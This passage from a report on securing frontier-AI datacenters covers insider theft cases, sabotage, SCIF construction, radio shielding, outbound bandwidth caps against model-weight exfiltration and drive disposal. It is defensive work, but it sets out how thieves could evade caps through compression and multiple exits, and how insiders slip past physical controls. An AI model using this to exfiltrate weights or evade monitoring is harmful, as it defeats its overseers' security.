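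He began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. To avoid detection, he copied text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. The indictment lists more than 1,000 files, while prosecutors at trial spoke of more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, without telling Google about either.

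Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when the engineer uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted the files as a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He kept his network access for another three weeks, during which he booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

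On 29 December Google learned that Ding had pitched his company to investors in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague, an intern according to Mint, said Ding had asked for this.

The worst failure was on 8 December, when Google relied on Ding's word even though it already had logs of the earlier uploads. A company that catches one unauthorised transfer should suspend the person's access that day and search everything they have moved before. The rule on outside work also failed, because it depended on Ding to report himself. The badge incident shows that a control that relies on colleagues may be easy to defeat, since the indictment mentions only a request to the intern and no bribe.

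Rescreening might not have helped with Ding, who joined on 13 May 2019. On the draft's 18-month cycle, his second rescreening would have fallen eight days before the first upload, and his third more than six months after the main series of uploads ended. The 13-month cycle would have put a rescreening in the middle of the series, in August 2022, when questions about outside work might have caught him. Dual authorisation wouldn't have applied, since engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs.

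Screening for links to a foreign government might also have missed Ding. The judge found too little evidence that he knew or intended, during the main period of theft, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The courts didn't provide much deterrence either. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months, which was above the standard range of zero to six months.

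### The open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014 someone opened a valve at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear power unit, and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. About 65,000 litres escaped in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine ran dry and its shaft seized before staff could stop it. The reactor was unharmed. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the combined cost of the repair and the outage at just under €140 million. The unit restarted on 19 December, according to Engie Electrabel's *Doel 4*.

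A valve at Belgium's Doel 4 nuclear reactor was opened without orders. World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward* quotes the country's nuclear regulator as seeing "strong indications" of a deliberate act. The investigation never established who did it, and The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that no camera covered the valve and that the badge system was poor. The plant began requiring two people in its strategic areas only after the incident.

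The missing control was two-person integrity. It might not have prevented the sabotage, but the saboteur would have needed a second person to help or look away. Investigators would also have had a list of pairs to question. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports that the regulator then extended the new measures, including access in pairs, to both of the country's nuclear sites.

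A datacenter could easily repeat the mistake. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. A datacenter's pumps and chillers may similarly sit outside its Red Zones, and the SL5 draft's two-person rule applies only inside them. An owner who worries about sabotage should list the valves, breakers and controls that one person could use to shut down a hall, and require pairs there too. Where that would take too many people, a lock and a camera, both of which Electrabel added after the incident, are a cheaper second choice.

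### What a private employer cannot find out

A company can't search intelligence files or ask a foreign government about a candidate. Lying on the government's SF-86 form is a federal crime, while lying on a private form mainly puts a job at risk. Thiergart and colleagues suggest closing this gap through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

Government clearance generally goes only to US citizens, so a developer that relied on it would exclude many of its researchers. It also isn't reliable enough to replace other controls. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held clearances while they spied for Moscow. The draft's main answer to weak vetting is dual authorisation, which is a convincing defence against a lone thief. By the arithmetic above, it probably isn't enough against a state that recruits several custodians at once. Government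 intelligence would help most in that case, because a warning that a foreign service is targeting the site's staff would be more useful than another interview.

### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowers

State laws limit how an employer may monitor and restrict staff. New York requires written notice before a company monitors staff email and internet use. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints, which affects biometric door readers. California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so some of the draft's restrictions on departing custodians may be unenforceable there. A site in Texas with administrators in several other states needs legal advice on each state's laws.

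These laws permit more monitoring than the objection suggests. With proper notice, an employer can log almost everything that happens on its own systems, and the draft includes an acknowledgement of monitoring even at SenL-1. The evidence in Ding's case was in Google's network logs and camera footage, so Google could have found it sooner without looking into his private life.

Rejecting every Chinese applicant because of China's National Intelligence Law would be a poor safeguard, since a capable state can recruit people of any nationality. US law also prohibits most discrimination by national origin and limits an employer's freedom to prefer citizens over permanent residents (Ding became one in 2021). It makes more sense to ask everyone the same questions about debts, outside jobs and relatives whom someone could threaten. An undisclosed company directorship is a warning sign regardless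 of nationality. Questions about relatives abroad will still weigh more heavily on immigrants, so a truthful answer should lead to a conversation about support and suitable duties rather than automatic refusal. The company should also let people appeal to someone outside the security team.

The same monitoring can expose an employee who has warned a regulator or a journalist about a dangerous model, even if the people doing the monitoring act in good faith. NIST advises insider threat teams to use personnel records, because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. Someone who keeps telling managers that a model is unsafe may end up with the same kind of record.

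A company can reduce this risk by applying dual authorisation to the monitoring. Opening an individual's file would require a stated reason and two approvals, one from outside the security chief's chain of command. An independent reviewer would check the log of searches. Staff also need a reporting channel that the security team can't read. If a thief claims to be a whistleblower, the company can protect the report and still investigate the copying, because warning a regulator about a model doesn't require taking its weights.

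## Walls, doors, alarms and radio shielding

The two-person rule in the SL5 draft starts at the edge of a Red Zone, so the site needs a boundary that nobody can cross unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues base this boundary on ICD 705, the US directive on classified rooms, which are known as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The building details are in the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, a government manual whose July 2021 version covers topics ranging from wall fastenings to alarm passwords.

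*ICS 705-1*, the standard behind the manual, is meant to provide protection against forced entry but only detection of covert entry. Someone with time and tools will get through most of the walls it allows, but the walls should slow them down, and breaking through should leave a hole that a guard will see.

### Layers around a sealed room

An intruder from outside should meet a fence, then a building with its own locks, then a controlled corridor, and only then the Red Zone. The US rules call this "security in depth", and it is meant to raise the chance of detecting someone before they reach the room. The requirement is easy to satisfy, though, because under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* any one of several arrangements can qualify, including a fenced compound with controlled gates, which most large datacenters already have.

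The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one barrier without gaps. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US military's building criteria for such rooms, requires the barrier to continue above false ceilings and below raised floors. In a data hall, cables and cooling air often run through these spaces, and a thin person may fit through them. The lightest wall in the manual is three layers of plasterboard on studs, packed with sound insulation. A room that stores secrets in the open and has no outer layers of security also needs steel mesh or plywood in its walls. A vault needs eight inches (20 cm) of reinforced concrete.

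Data halls need far more pipes and ducts than offices do, and each one makes a hole in the walls, floor or ceiling. If a duct opening is larger than a sheet of A4 paper, the builder generally has to weld bars or a grille across it and add a hatch so inspectors can check that nobody has cut through. The SL5 draft also bans windows except where safety codes require them, and any required windows must be shielded and impossible to open.

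People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where the second opens only after the first has closed. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and that person must prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a badge and a fingerprint. ICD 705 recommends vestibules mainly to block the view and muffle sound, while Thiergart and colleagues use them at every Red Zone entrance and exit to control who passes through.

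Server racks don't fit through a one-person vestibule, so a data hall also needs a loading door. The manual allows steel roll-up doors with an alarm and deadbolts on the inside. During a delivery, though, the door is open and the guards at it are the only barrier.

### Alarms and the people who run them

Motion sensors cover the inside of the room, and door switches signal when a door opens. The alarm system must be independent of the fire system and encrypt its signals to the monitoring station. If the alarm system fails, cleared staff must occupy the room, or guards must watch its perimeter, until the system works again. The manual also limits false alarms to one every 30 days for each section of the system, because guards will probably respond more slowly after many false alarms.

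How fast guards must arrive depends on how secrets are stored in the room. In "closed storage", staff lock everything in government-approved safes when they leave, and guards have 15 minutes. In "open storage", the material stays out, and the SL5 draft gives guards 5 minutes. A rack is not an approved safe, so a data hall would presumably count as open storage. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* allows 15 minutes for open storage too if the site has security in depth.

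Alarm administrators are insiders too, so the system records who arms and disarms it and shows the monitoring station's staff when someone puts a sensor into maintenance mode. A site could also require two people to approve silencing a sensor on a hall that holds model weights.

### The timing rule

Locks and walls only delay an intruder, and the delay helps only once someone has detected the intrusion. Physical protection therefore requires that, after detection, the remaining barriers and tasks take the intruder longer than the guards take to arrive.

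Suppose a thief cuts through a building's outer door and reaches a data hall after 120 seconds. The first alarm is on the hall door. After it sounds, the thief needs 60 seconds to break into a cage, 90 seconds to remove the drives and 60 seconds to escape, or 210 seconds in total. The guards take 300 seconds to arrive, so they are 90 seconds too late. The delay at the strong outer door doesn't help them, because no alarm has sounded yet.

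One fix is to put an alarm on the outer door. The first 120 seconds then count, which gives 330 seconds of delay against a 300-second response. The other is to station guards inside the building, so they arrive in 180 seconds. Either fix leaves a margin of 30 seconds, which is thin because real times vary. For the last column of the table, we assume that delay and response times are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 40 and 30 seconds, so their difference has a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²), or 50 seconds.

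| | Delay after alarm | Guards arrive | Margin | Chance guards are in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 210 s | 300 s | −90 s | 4% |
| Alarm on the outer door | 330 s | 300 s | +30 s | 73% |
| Guards in the building | 210 s | 180 s | +30 s | 73% |
| Both repairs | 330 s | 180 s | +150 s | 99.9% |

These odds assume that the alarm always works. If it misses one intruder in ten, the 73% falls to about 65%, and even a site with both repairs stops only 90% of intruders.

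Sabotage is harder to interrupt than theft because a saboteur does the damage before trying to leave. If the same intruder spends those 90 seconds wrecking the rack, the site can no longer use the 60-second escape to stop them. Either repair alone would then fall 30 seconds short, so the site needs both.

By the same arithmetic, the 15-minute allowance seems generous. For guards who take 15 minutes to arrive in time, the intruder has to trip an alarm at least 15 minutes before finishing, and a plasterboard wall won't delay anyone that long. The allowance makes sense if the outer layers raise the alarm early, which a fence without sensors doesn't do.

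### Why the rule protects less against an insider

A technician with a valid badge and a key can walk through the vestibule, unlock the cage and reach the rack without breaking anything. The barriers don't slow the technician down, and no alarm triggers a response. Under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, motion sensors guard the room when it is empty, and authorised entry during working hours must not set off an alarm. In a data hall staffed around the clock, the motion sensors may never be on.

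Two measures can give guards back some of the time they need to respond. The manual requires alarm systems that can keep some points armed while others are off, so the site could leave every rack door armed and disarm one only for a current work order. An exit vestibule adds delay if its outer door stays shut until a guard has searched the person for drives. Neither measure does much to stop a technician with a genuine work order from loosening a pipe.

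Emergency exits have to open from the inside, so an insider can avoid the search by setting off the fire alarm and leaving with the crowd. Under the manual, these doors stay alarmed day and night. Guards should also watch them from outside during an evacuation and know how to search people at the assembly point without holding them near a fire.

Rules that keep cameras out of secure rooms can make insiders harder to catch. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones from Red Zones because a compromised camera can show an attacker everything in the room. *UFC 4-010-05* allows a camera outside the main entrance only if it can't see inside. Yet camera footage exposed the badge-sharing at Google, and the lack of a camera hampered the investigation at Doel 4. An owner who follows the draft has to rely on escorts and rack-door logs inside the Red Zone, but can and should put cameras in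 the pump rooms and electrical rooms outside it.

### Leaks through radio waves and power lines

Electric currents that switch on and off give off radio waves, and someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to work out from them what a machine is processing. A computer's power draw also changes with its work, so the supply line can carry information out of the building. The US government calls the study and control of these leaks TEMPEST. An article by a filter maker in Power Systems Design describes how cables pick up signals inside the secure area and carry them past the guards to where someone can tap them unnoticed.

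The remedy is a continuous metal shell with a filter on every power line. Data can enter through optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity. Metal pipes and ducts can carry signals too, so *UFC 4-010-05* has builders ground a sprinkler pipe within six inches (15 cm) of the wall and insert a short non-conducting section in an air duct.

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB cuts the power that gets through by a factor of ten. The SL5 draft requires racks with 100 dB of shielding, from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, for machines in Weight Enclaves that process protected models. At 100 dB, one ten-billionth of the power escapes. A radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, so by a rough calculation a signal readable up to 1 km from an unshielded rack would be readable only within 1 cm of a shielded one. At 80 dB the distance would be 10 cm.

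The 100 dB figure comes from specification 94-106 (1994) by the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. A room built to ICD 705 won't reach it. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that reaching 100 dB takes shielding on all six sides, along with special doors and filters.

Shielded racks are on sale, but probably none yet suits frontier AI servers. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) offers up to 80 dB of shielding. The stronger model in ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) offers up to 100 dB at 10 GHz, but that is only the top of the frequency range the draft covers. It holds 3,000 pounds (1,361 kg) and has an optional fan tray. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks weighs about that much and gives off around 120 kilowatts of heat. That much heat requires liquid cooling, so the shield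 would need openings for the pipes. Technicians would also interrupt the shielding whenever they opened a door for one of the site's daily repairs.

### Whether a datacenter needs the shielding

The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, one of the draft's sources, requires radio shielding only where a TEMPEST specialist asks for it, because the controlled land around a building may already weaken the signals enough. A large campus in Texas is therefore less likely to need shielding than an office in central San Francisco. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions how much shielding the racks need and whether to isolate Weight Enclaves by rack, room or building.

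Ordinary datacenter standards don't help either. *Electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres*, a vendor's paper, finds no specific shielding requirement in ISO 27001, the EU's NIS2 directive or the UK's guidance. The vendor treats this as a gap, but has an interest in doing so. The standards leave the decision to a risk assessment, and an operator may reasonably conclude that a site has more urgent problems.

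The best argument against shielding every rack is the distance between the chips and an attacker outside the site. Academic researchers have recovered neural-network weights from small Nvidia boards by holding a probe close to the chip. Picking out one accelerator among 50,000 from beyond a fence would be much harder, and copying terabytes this way would be slow. Encryption keys are a more realistic target, because a key is only a few hundred bits long and can decrypt a stolen checkpoint.

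The best argument for shielding is that an insider can bring a receiver to the rack or hide a transmitter in a server. A Wi-Fi transmitter puts out roughly a tenth of a watt. With 80 dB of shielding, about a billionth of a watt gets out, far too little for an ordinary receiver at the fence to pick up. An owner could therefore shield the machines that handle keys first, accept 80 dB for other racks, and spend the savings on searching people and inspecting hardware. An owner planning against a top-priority state operation has more reason to pay for 100 dB, but should first measure what leaks from the racks.

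### Sabotage of power, cooling and fire systems

Critical sites usually have spare equipment. *UFC 4-010-05* describes the common "N+1" arrangement, in which a site that needs two generators installs three. This works well against breakdowns, which mostly affect one machine at a time, but a saboteur can disable two machines, or the one controller or fuel line that all three share. Under the same criteria, two utility connections count as redundant only if they take separate routes. Owners should likewise give redundant machines separate pipes, control cables and passwords.

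Plant shared between halls is hard to secure. If a secure hall and an ordinary hall draw chilled water from the same pumps, a contractor who maintains the ordinary hall can stop the cooling in both, and may have had little vetting. ICD 705 discourages running other areas' pipes through the secure room, which protects the room from eavesdropping but doesn't protect the pumps outside. Thiergart and colleagues leave the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire systems between Red Zones as an open question.

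Giving the secure hall its own plant is the cleanest option and the most expensive. A cheaper option is to give the hall its own backup pump and isolation valves, with controls inside the Red Zone, so that staff can cut it off from the shared loop. At a minimum, the owner should guard the shared pump room, and vet the people who enter it, to the standard of the most sensitive hall it serves. The main breakers need the same protection, particularly if the site also plans to use them for remote shutdown.

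Fire suppression systems can damage equipment even when they work as intended. In September 2016, ING Bank tested the gas fire suppression at its datacenter in Bucharest, and the noise of the escaping gas damaged dozens of hard drives and took the bank's services offline for about ten hours. An insider with access to the release panel could do the same on purpose. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government datacenter in Daejeon started while workers were moving the batteries and put 647 government systems out of service. Both incidents were accidents, but they show how much one person in a plant room could destroy without approaching a server, and why a second person should watch battery work.

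### Attacks from outside

Bollards and a winding approach road stop most vehicles cheaply, but drones are harder to stop. In March 2026, during fighting in the Gulf, drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. A private company in the US generally may not shoot down or jam a drone, so its practical options are to put screens over transformers and chillers and to keep copies of model checkpoints at another secure site.

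Attackers have also planned bombings. In 2021 a US court sentenced Seth Pendley to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon datacenter in Virginia. The FBI had arrested him when he collected fake explosives from an undercover agent.

Arsonists may be able to cut a datacenter's power without approaching the site. In January 2026, arsonists in Berlin burned power cables on a bridge and cut off electricity to about 45,000 households, some for days. On-site generation helps for as long as the fuel supply lasts.

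### Cost, building time and existing sites

The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body whose members sell security equipment, cites an old rule of thumb that physical security takes 1 to 1.5% of a datacenter's construction cost, or $10 million to $15 million per $1 billion. It warns that many projects now need more. The warning is still plausible, since a budget of that size was never meant to pay for shielded racks or separate cooling.

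Estimates for the highest level are much rougher. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Abilene is not an SL5 facility but is in the same price range, so the figure doesn't show how much the security adds. Nevo, who worked on RAND's scale, says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes studying which existing buildings could be upgraded, then building small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch, and then building the large sites. The proposal gives no construction schedule for the large sites, and Thiergart and colleagues say only that such work takes years.

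Owners can still improve an existing site considerably. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* allows them to keep brick or concrete walls that are as strong as new ones would be. They can add alarms, vestibules, duct bars and better locks one hall at a time. Shielding the floor beneath working racks or splitting a shared cooling loop is much harder, and the distance between the hall and the road is fixed. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* therefore recommends involving security staff before buying or leasing the land. *UFC 4-010-05* similarly calls for the TEMPEST review early in planning to avoid expensive changes.

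Builders are insiders too, and they see inside the walls before they are closed. ICD 705 requires a security plan before the owner awards the construction contract. The plan can include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. When work continues next to a running hall, as it did at Abilene, the owner also has to put up barriers between the builders and the computers. With thousands of workers on site, it is probably most practical to reserve the Red Zone's walls and cable routes for a small vetted crew and to photograph every wall before it is closed.

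### Testing with hired intruders

A company can test its security by hiring people to break in. Nevo wants government teams to do this every quarter at strategically important sites, with tests that include physical intrusion and attacks that start with an insider's credentials. At a datacenter, an insider test might mean giving a tester a real contractor's badge and a work order for one pump, then seeing how many other rooms the tester can enter. To show they reached a valve, the tester can put a sticker on it instead of turning it.

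A useful report records when the tester passed each barrier, when the first alarm sounded and when guards arrived, so that the owner can replace the assumed numbers in the timing rule with measured ones. Security often fails in ordinary ways, such as when an employee holds a door open or a guard resets an alarm without looking inside. The worst result is that the tester reaches the rack and staff learn of it only from the report.

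The team should start some break-in tests from inside the building, because a test that stops at the fence provides little evidence about the data hall's security. Even if ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and ten attempts take two and a half years at one per quarter. Shielding needs its own tests, after installation and again after repairs, because a factory certificate can't show whether a seal has been damaged since.

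Testers also need permission from everyone who controls the building. In September 2019, officers in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside the county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the courthouse, and its sheriff disputed the state's right to order a break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. At a site like Abilene, OpenAI would need written agreement from Crusoe and Oracle before sending in testers, and the few people who sign it would have to keep the test date secret from the guards.

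## Limiting what can leave the site

A thief who reaches the rack must still get terabytes of data out of the site to steal a frontier model's weights. The answers the model sends to users are much smaller, at about 3 kilobytes per page of text. A site can therefore limit its outgoing connection to a speed that is fast enough for answers but far too slow for copying the model.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains why limiting outgoing data works against any method of attack. If only 10 gigabytes leave a datacenter over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. This holds even if the thief is an administrator with every password, as long as the limit is in hardware that no password can change.

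### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a datacenter link, copying it takes about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft before it is complete. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table applies this formula to exits of 1 megabit per second. The 0.1% in the last column is the paper's assumption, and the 1% represents a more watchful site.

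| What the thief copies | Time needed | Undetected, at 1% per day | Undetected, at 0.1% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB through one exit | 185 days | 16% | 83% |
| 2 TB through five exits | 37 days | 69% | 96% |
| 2 TB, compressed to a sixteenth | 12 days | 89% | 99% |
| A small model of 10 GB | 22 hours | 99% | 99.9% |

A cap without good monitoring is therefore a weak defence. The state hackers RAND describes can stay hidden for far longer than 185 days, so the delay alone won't stop them. But the times in the table are for a thief who can use all the outbound bandwidth. One who has to hide the data in ordinary traffic might get a tenth of it, and would need ten times as long.

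Compression is the biggest uncertainty. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to a sixteenth of its size and retrained it briefly. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 1.6 percentage points. When they shrank a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold and retrained it on less data, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They found signs that larger models compress better, but for those models they measured only the errors in the weights, not performance. Sixteenfold is therefore only a planning figure for frontier models. Training the weights to resist compression made them only 3 to 10% harder to compress.

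An owner can calculate the bandwidth cap from the compressed size and how long copying should take. For 125 gigabytes to take a year, the cap has to be about 32 kilobits per second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem.

### What users and researchers need

Brown and colleagues also estimate how much data different kinds of users receive per day. The last column of the table shows how many users of each kind a 1-megabit exit could serve if demand were constant throughout the day.

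| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 360,000 |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 7,000 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 356 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 9 |

A service with 100 million text users would need about 278 megabits per second, enough to carry 2 terabytes out in 16 hours. A simple cap on uncompressed answers therefore doesn't work for a popular text product, let alone one that serves video.

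Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 Redwood Research post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, is more optimistic because answers compress well. The site keeps one copy of a weaker model inside the exit and another outside. Both copies predict the next word of the answer, and the site sends only the information needed to correct the prediction, so predictable words need almost no data.

Greenblatt imagines a 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 0.1 bits per token, the books would fit in 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But the post's experiment only got somewhat below 1 bit per token, and at 1 bit the books would take up as much space as the model. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to use physical theft, and a 60% chance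 of being a useful line of defence.

Rinberg and colleagues have since halved the size of the compressed text, to about a tenth of the original, by adapting the weaker model to the subject of the conversation. However, the two copies of the model have to make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between chips can garble the result.

They also tested a more extreme design in which the strong model answers only ten yes-or-no questions from a weak one, which then writes the answer. On problems that the weak model had failed to solve but the stronger models had solved, it got between 7% and 72% right, depending on the test. But much of the gain seems to come from the extra thinking, because the weak model did about as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, and better on two of the eight.

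Researchers may need more bandwidth than text users. If 100 of them each export a gigabyte of logs and measurements a day, together they need about 9 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues recommend moving such work inside the Weight Enclave, so only summaries leave it. The site can also remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary.

### Finding and guarding every exit

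Capping the main line's data rate achieves little if the management network, the building management system or a contractor's cellular modem has its own outside connection. Greenblatt proposes a building with a single entrance for people, power and data, and an outgoing cable that physically can't carry more than the permitted rate. Optical splitters copy the outgoing light to several independent counters, ideally built with different hardware, so that compromising one design isn't enough to hide the traffic. Incoming data can arrive over separate one-way fibres, with a transmitter outside and only a receiver inside.

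An insider could replace the limiting device with an ordinary switch, so the device should be in a locked cabinet that takes two people to open, and at least one traffic counter should be somewhere else. The counters should also add up traffic over months, because a patient thief will stay below the threshold for a daily alarm.

Another approach is to check the content of the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes rerunning requests and flagging answers the model was unlikely to give, since these may contain hidden data. It also recommends letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in.

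These limits don't stop an attacker from running the model inside the site, which Greenblatt considers less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious problem. They also do little to protect research secrets, which are small enough to get out within those limits.

### Isolation and training at several sites

The SL5 draft bans external connections from the protected network, which therefore can't host a public service directly. Offices and datacenters may join the network through encrypted links, each with at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. The rules are stricter for Weight Enclaves, each of which must be in a single facility, with a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data and no direct network connection to another enclave. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose the rate, but say that a company whose outputs aren't much smaller than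 its weights needs other controls.

Anything too large for the capped line has to travel on encrypted physical media. The cap may rule out training one model at several sites, because the sites normally have to exchange updates about as large as the model, often many times an hour. At 1 megabit per second, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 185 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that even a ten-hour exchange may be slow enough to discourage training across separate groups of chips. If assessors treat each building as its own facility, the cap would also prevent the eight buildings at Abilene from training a model together.

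Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could get around this with a form of training in which they exchange updates once a day on physical media. They leave open whether long-distance encrypted links could be safe enough. A company that plans to train across several campuses should settle this before it builds them.

In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) asked whether a company could keep running models for users at all at SL5. Thiergart also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A company with such copies should remove them first, since a cap on what leaves the datacenter doesn't protect them.

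### What Anthropic has deployed

The AI developer Anthropic has limited the rate at which data can leave its systems since at least May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls "preliminary" and does not state the rate. The company said it had already had to learn how data left its systems to do this work, which helped it detect attacks. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing model weights before being detected became very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks.

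The controls were part of a security standard that excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its scope. Anthropic defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. That definition would include most of the custodians and administrators discussed here, so the document is not evidence that the cap would stop them.

In the August 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that it has built prototypes of isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity is lost. It did not focus on physical security to match. It plans to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

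### What people can carry out

Once a site has capped its network bandwidth, the fastest way to take data out is on drives carried in people's pockets or on the repair cart. A courier who carries 2 terabytes a day moves as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second line. A 2-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail, and a quick search can easily miss it.

**Removable media** can carry attacks in as well as data out. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's air-gapped Natanz plant, probably arrived on a USB drive. A site should block or remove unused ports and allow only numbered drives that it has issued. A drive that has been inside a Red Zone should stay there unless it is part of an approved transfer.

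**Failed drives** are harder to control because they have to be replaced. A drive that no longer responds may still hold readable data, and staff can't overwrite it. If the drive has encrypted everything since its first use, they can destroy every copy of the key instead. Warranties often require the customer to return the faulty part, so before buying drives, the owner should negotiate the right to keep any that fail.

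**Returned accelerators** are less risky than drives. Their high-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so leaving a board unplugged for a day inside the Red Zone erases any weights in it. But the board's firmware chips keep their contents, and an insider could have hidden an encryption key there. If 2% of a building's 50,000 accelerators failed each year and each cost $30,000, an owner who destroyed every failed board would forgo up to $30 million a year in replacements. It may be cheaper to pay the manufacturer to examine failed boards on site. Before any board leaves, the site should also remove its hardware identity from the list of trusted chips, so that nobody can use it to impersonate a working one.

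**Retired servers** contain storage in parts that a technician may overlook, such as start-up drives, management controllers and some network cards. The owner needs a list of every such part for each server model.

### From removal to witnessed destruction

Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" for media but has no detailed rules on disposal. A site could use the following procedure for a drive:

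1. On installation, staff record the drive's serial number and position, and switch on encryption.
2. When the drive fails, the monitoring system opens a work order. Two people compare the serial number with the order before they pull the drive.
3. At the rack, they seal it in a numbered bag, and both sign the record.
4. A key custodian destroys the drive's encryption key and logs the time.
5. The pair take the bag to a locked store inside the Red Zone. Someone who doesn't remove drives counts the bags every week.
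6. Two people, one of them from another team, open the bag, check the serial number again and watch the shredder destroy the drive. Flash drives need a fine shredder, because a coarse one can leave whole memory chips intact. The NSA's limit is 2 millimetres.
7. Both witnesses sign for that serial number, and someone outside the datacenter team compares the record with the inventory.

The shredder should be inside the Red Zone, so that no intact drive has to leave. Because the SL5 draft bans cameras there, witnesses' accounts are the main evidence that drives were destroyed. At a shared site like Abilene, where Oracle owns the hardware, OpenAI would need a contractual right to send a witness.

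The clearest sign of a broken chain of custody is a serial number that appears in the inventory but not in a rack, the store or the destruction record. Other signs are a bag with the wrong number, an unexplained hour between a drive leaving the rack and reaching the store, or a certificate that lists "40 drives" without serial numbers. Staff should also test a sample of "failed" drives before shredding them. If several work and the same technician reported them all, that person may have been collecting drives.

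Data can leave a site on discarded hardware, as happened at Morgan Stanley, a US bank. The bank hired a moving company to clear out two datacenters, though the company had no experience of destroying data. The company sold some of the equipment, and drives with customers' data ended up in an online auction. In a separate disposal, the bank lost track of 42 servers and found that it had never activated the encryption on some of its devices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $35 million in 2022.

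If a drive that held weights goes missing, the site should stop all outgoing media, replace any keys that could unlock the drive and search everyone's recent transfers. It has to assume that someone has the model unless it can show that the drive was encrypted and the key no longer exists. A hidden mark in the weights may help to trace the copy. Brown and colleagues embedded one that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

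## Seals, enclosures and hardware that reacts to tampering

Exit searches and bandwidth limits can stop data and drives from leaving the site, but they don't stop a technician from planting a small transmitter or a board with altered firmware in a server. Detecting that requires hardware that shows when someone has opened it. Hardware that holds the most valuable secrets should also destroy them before an intruder can read them.

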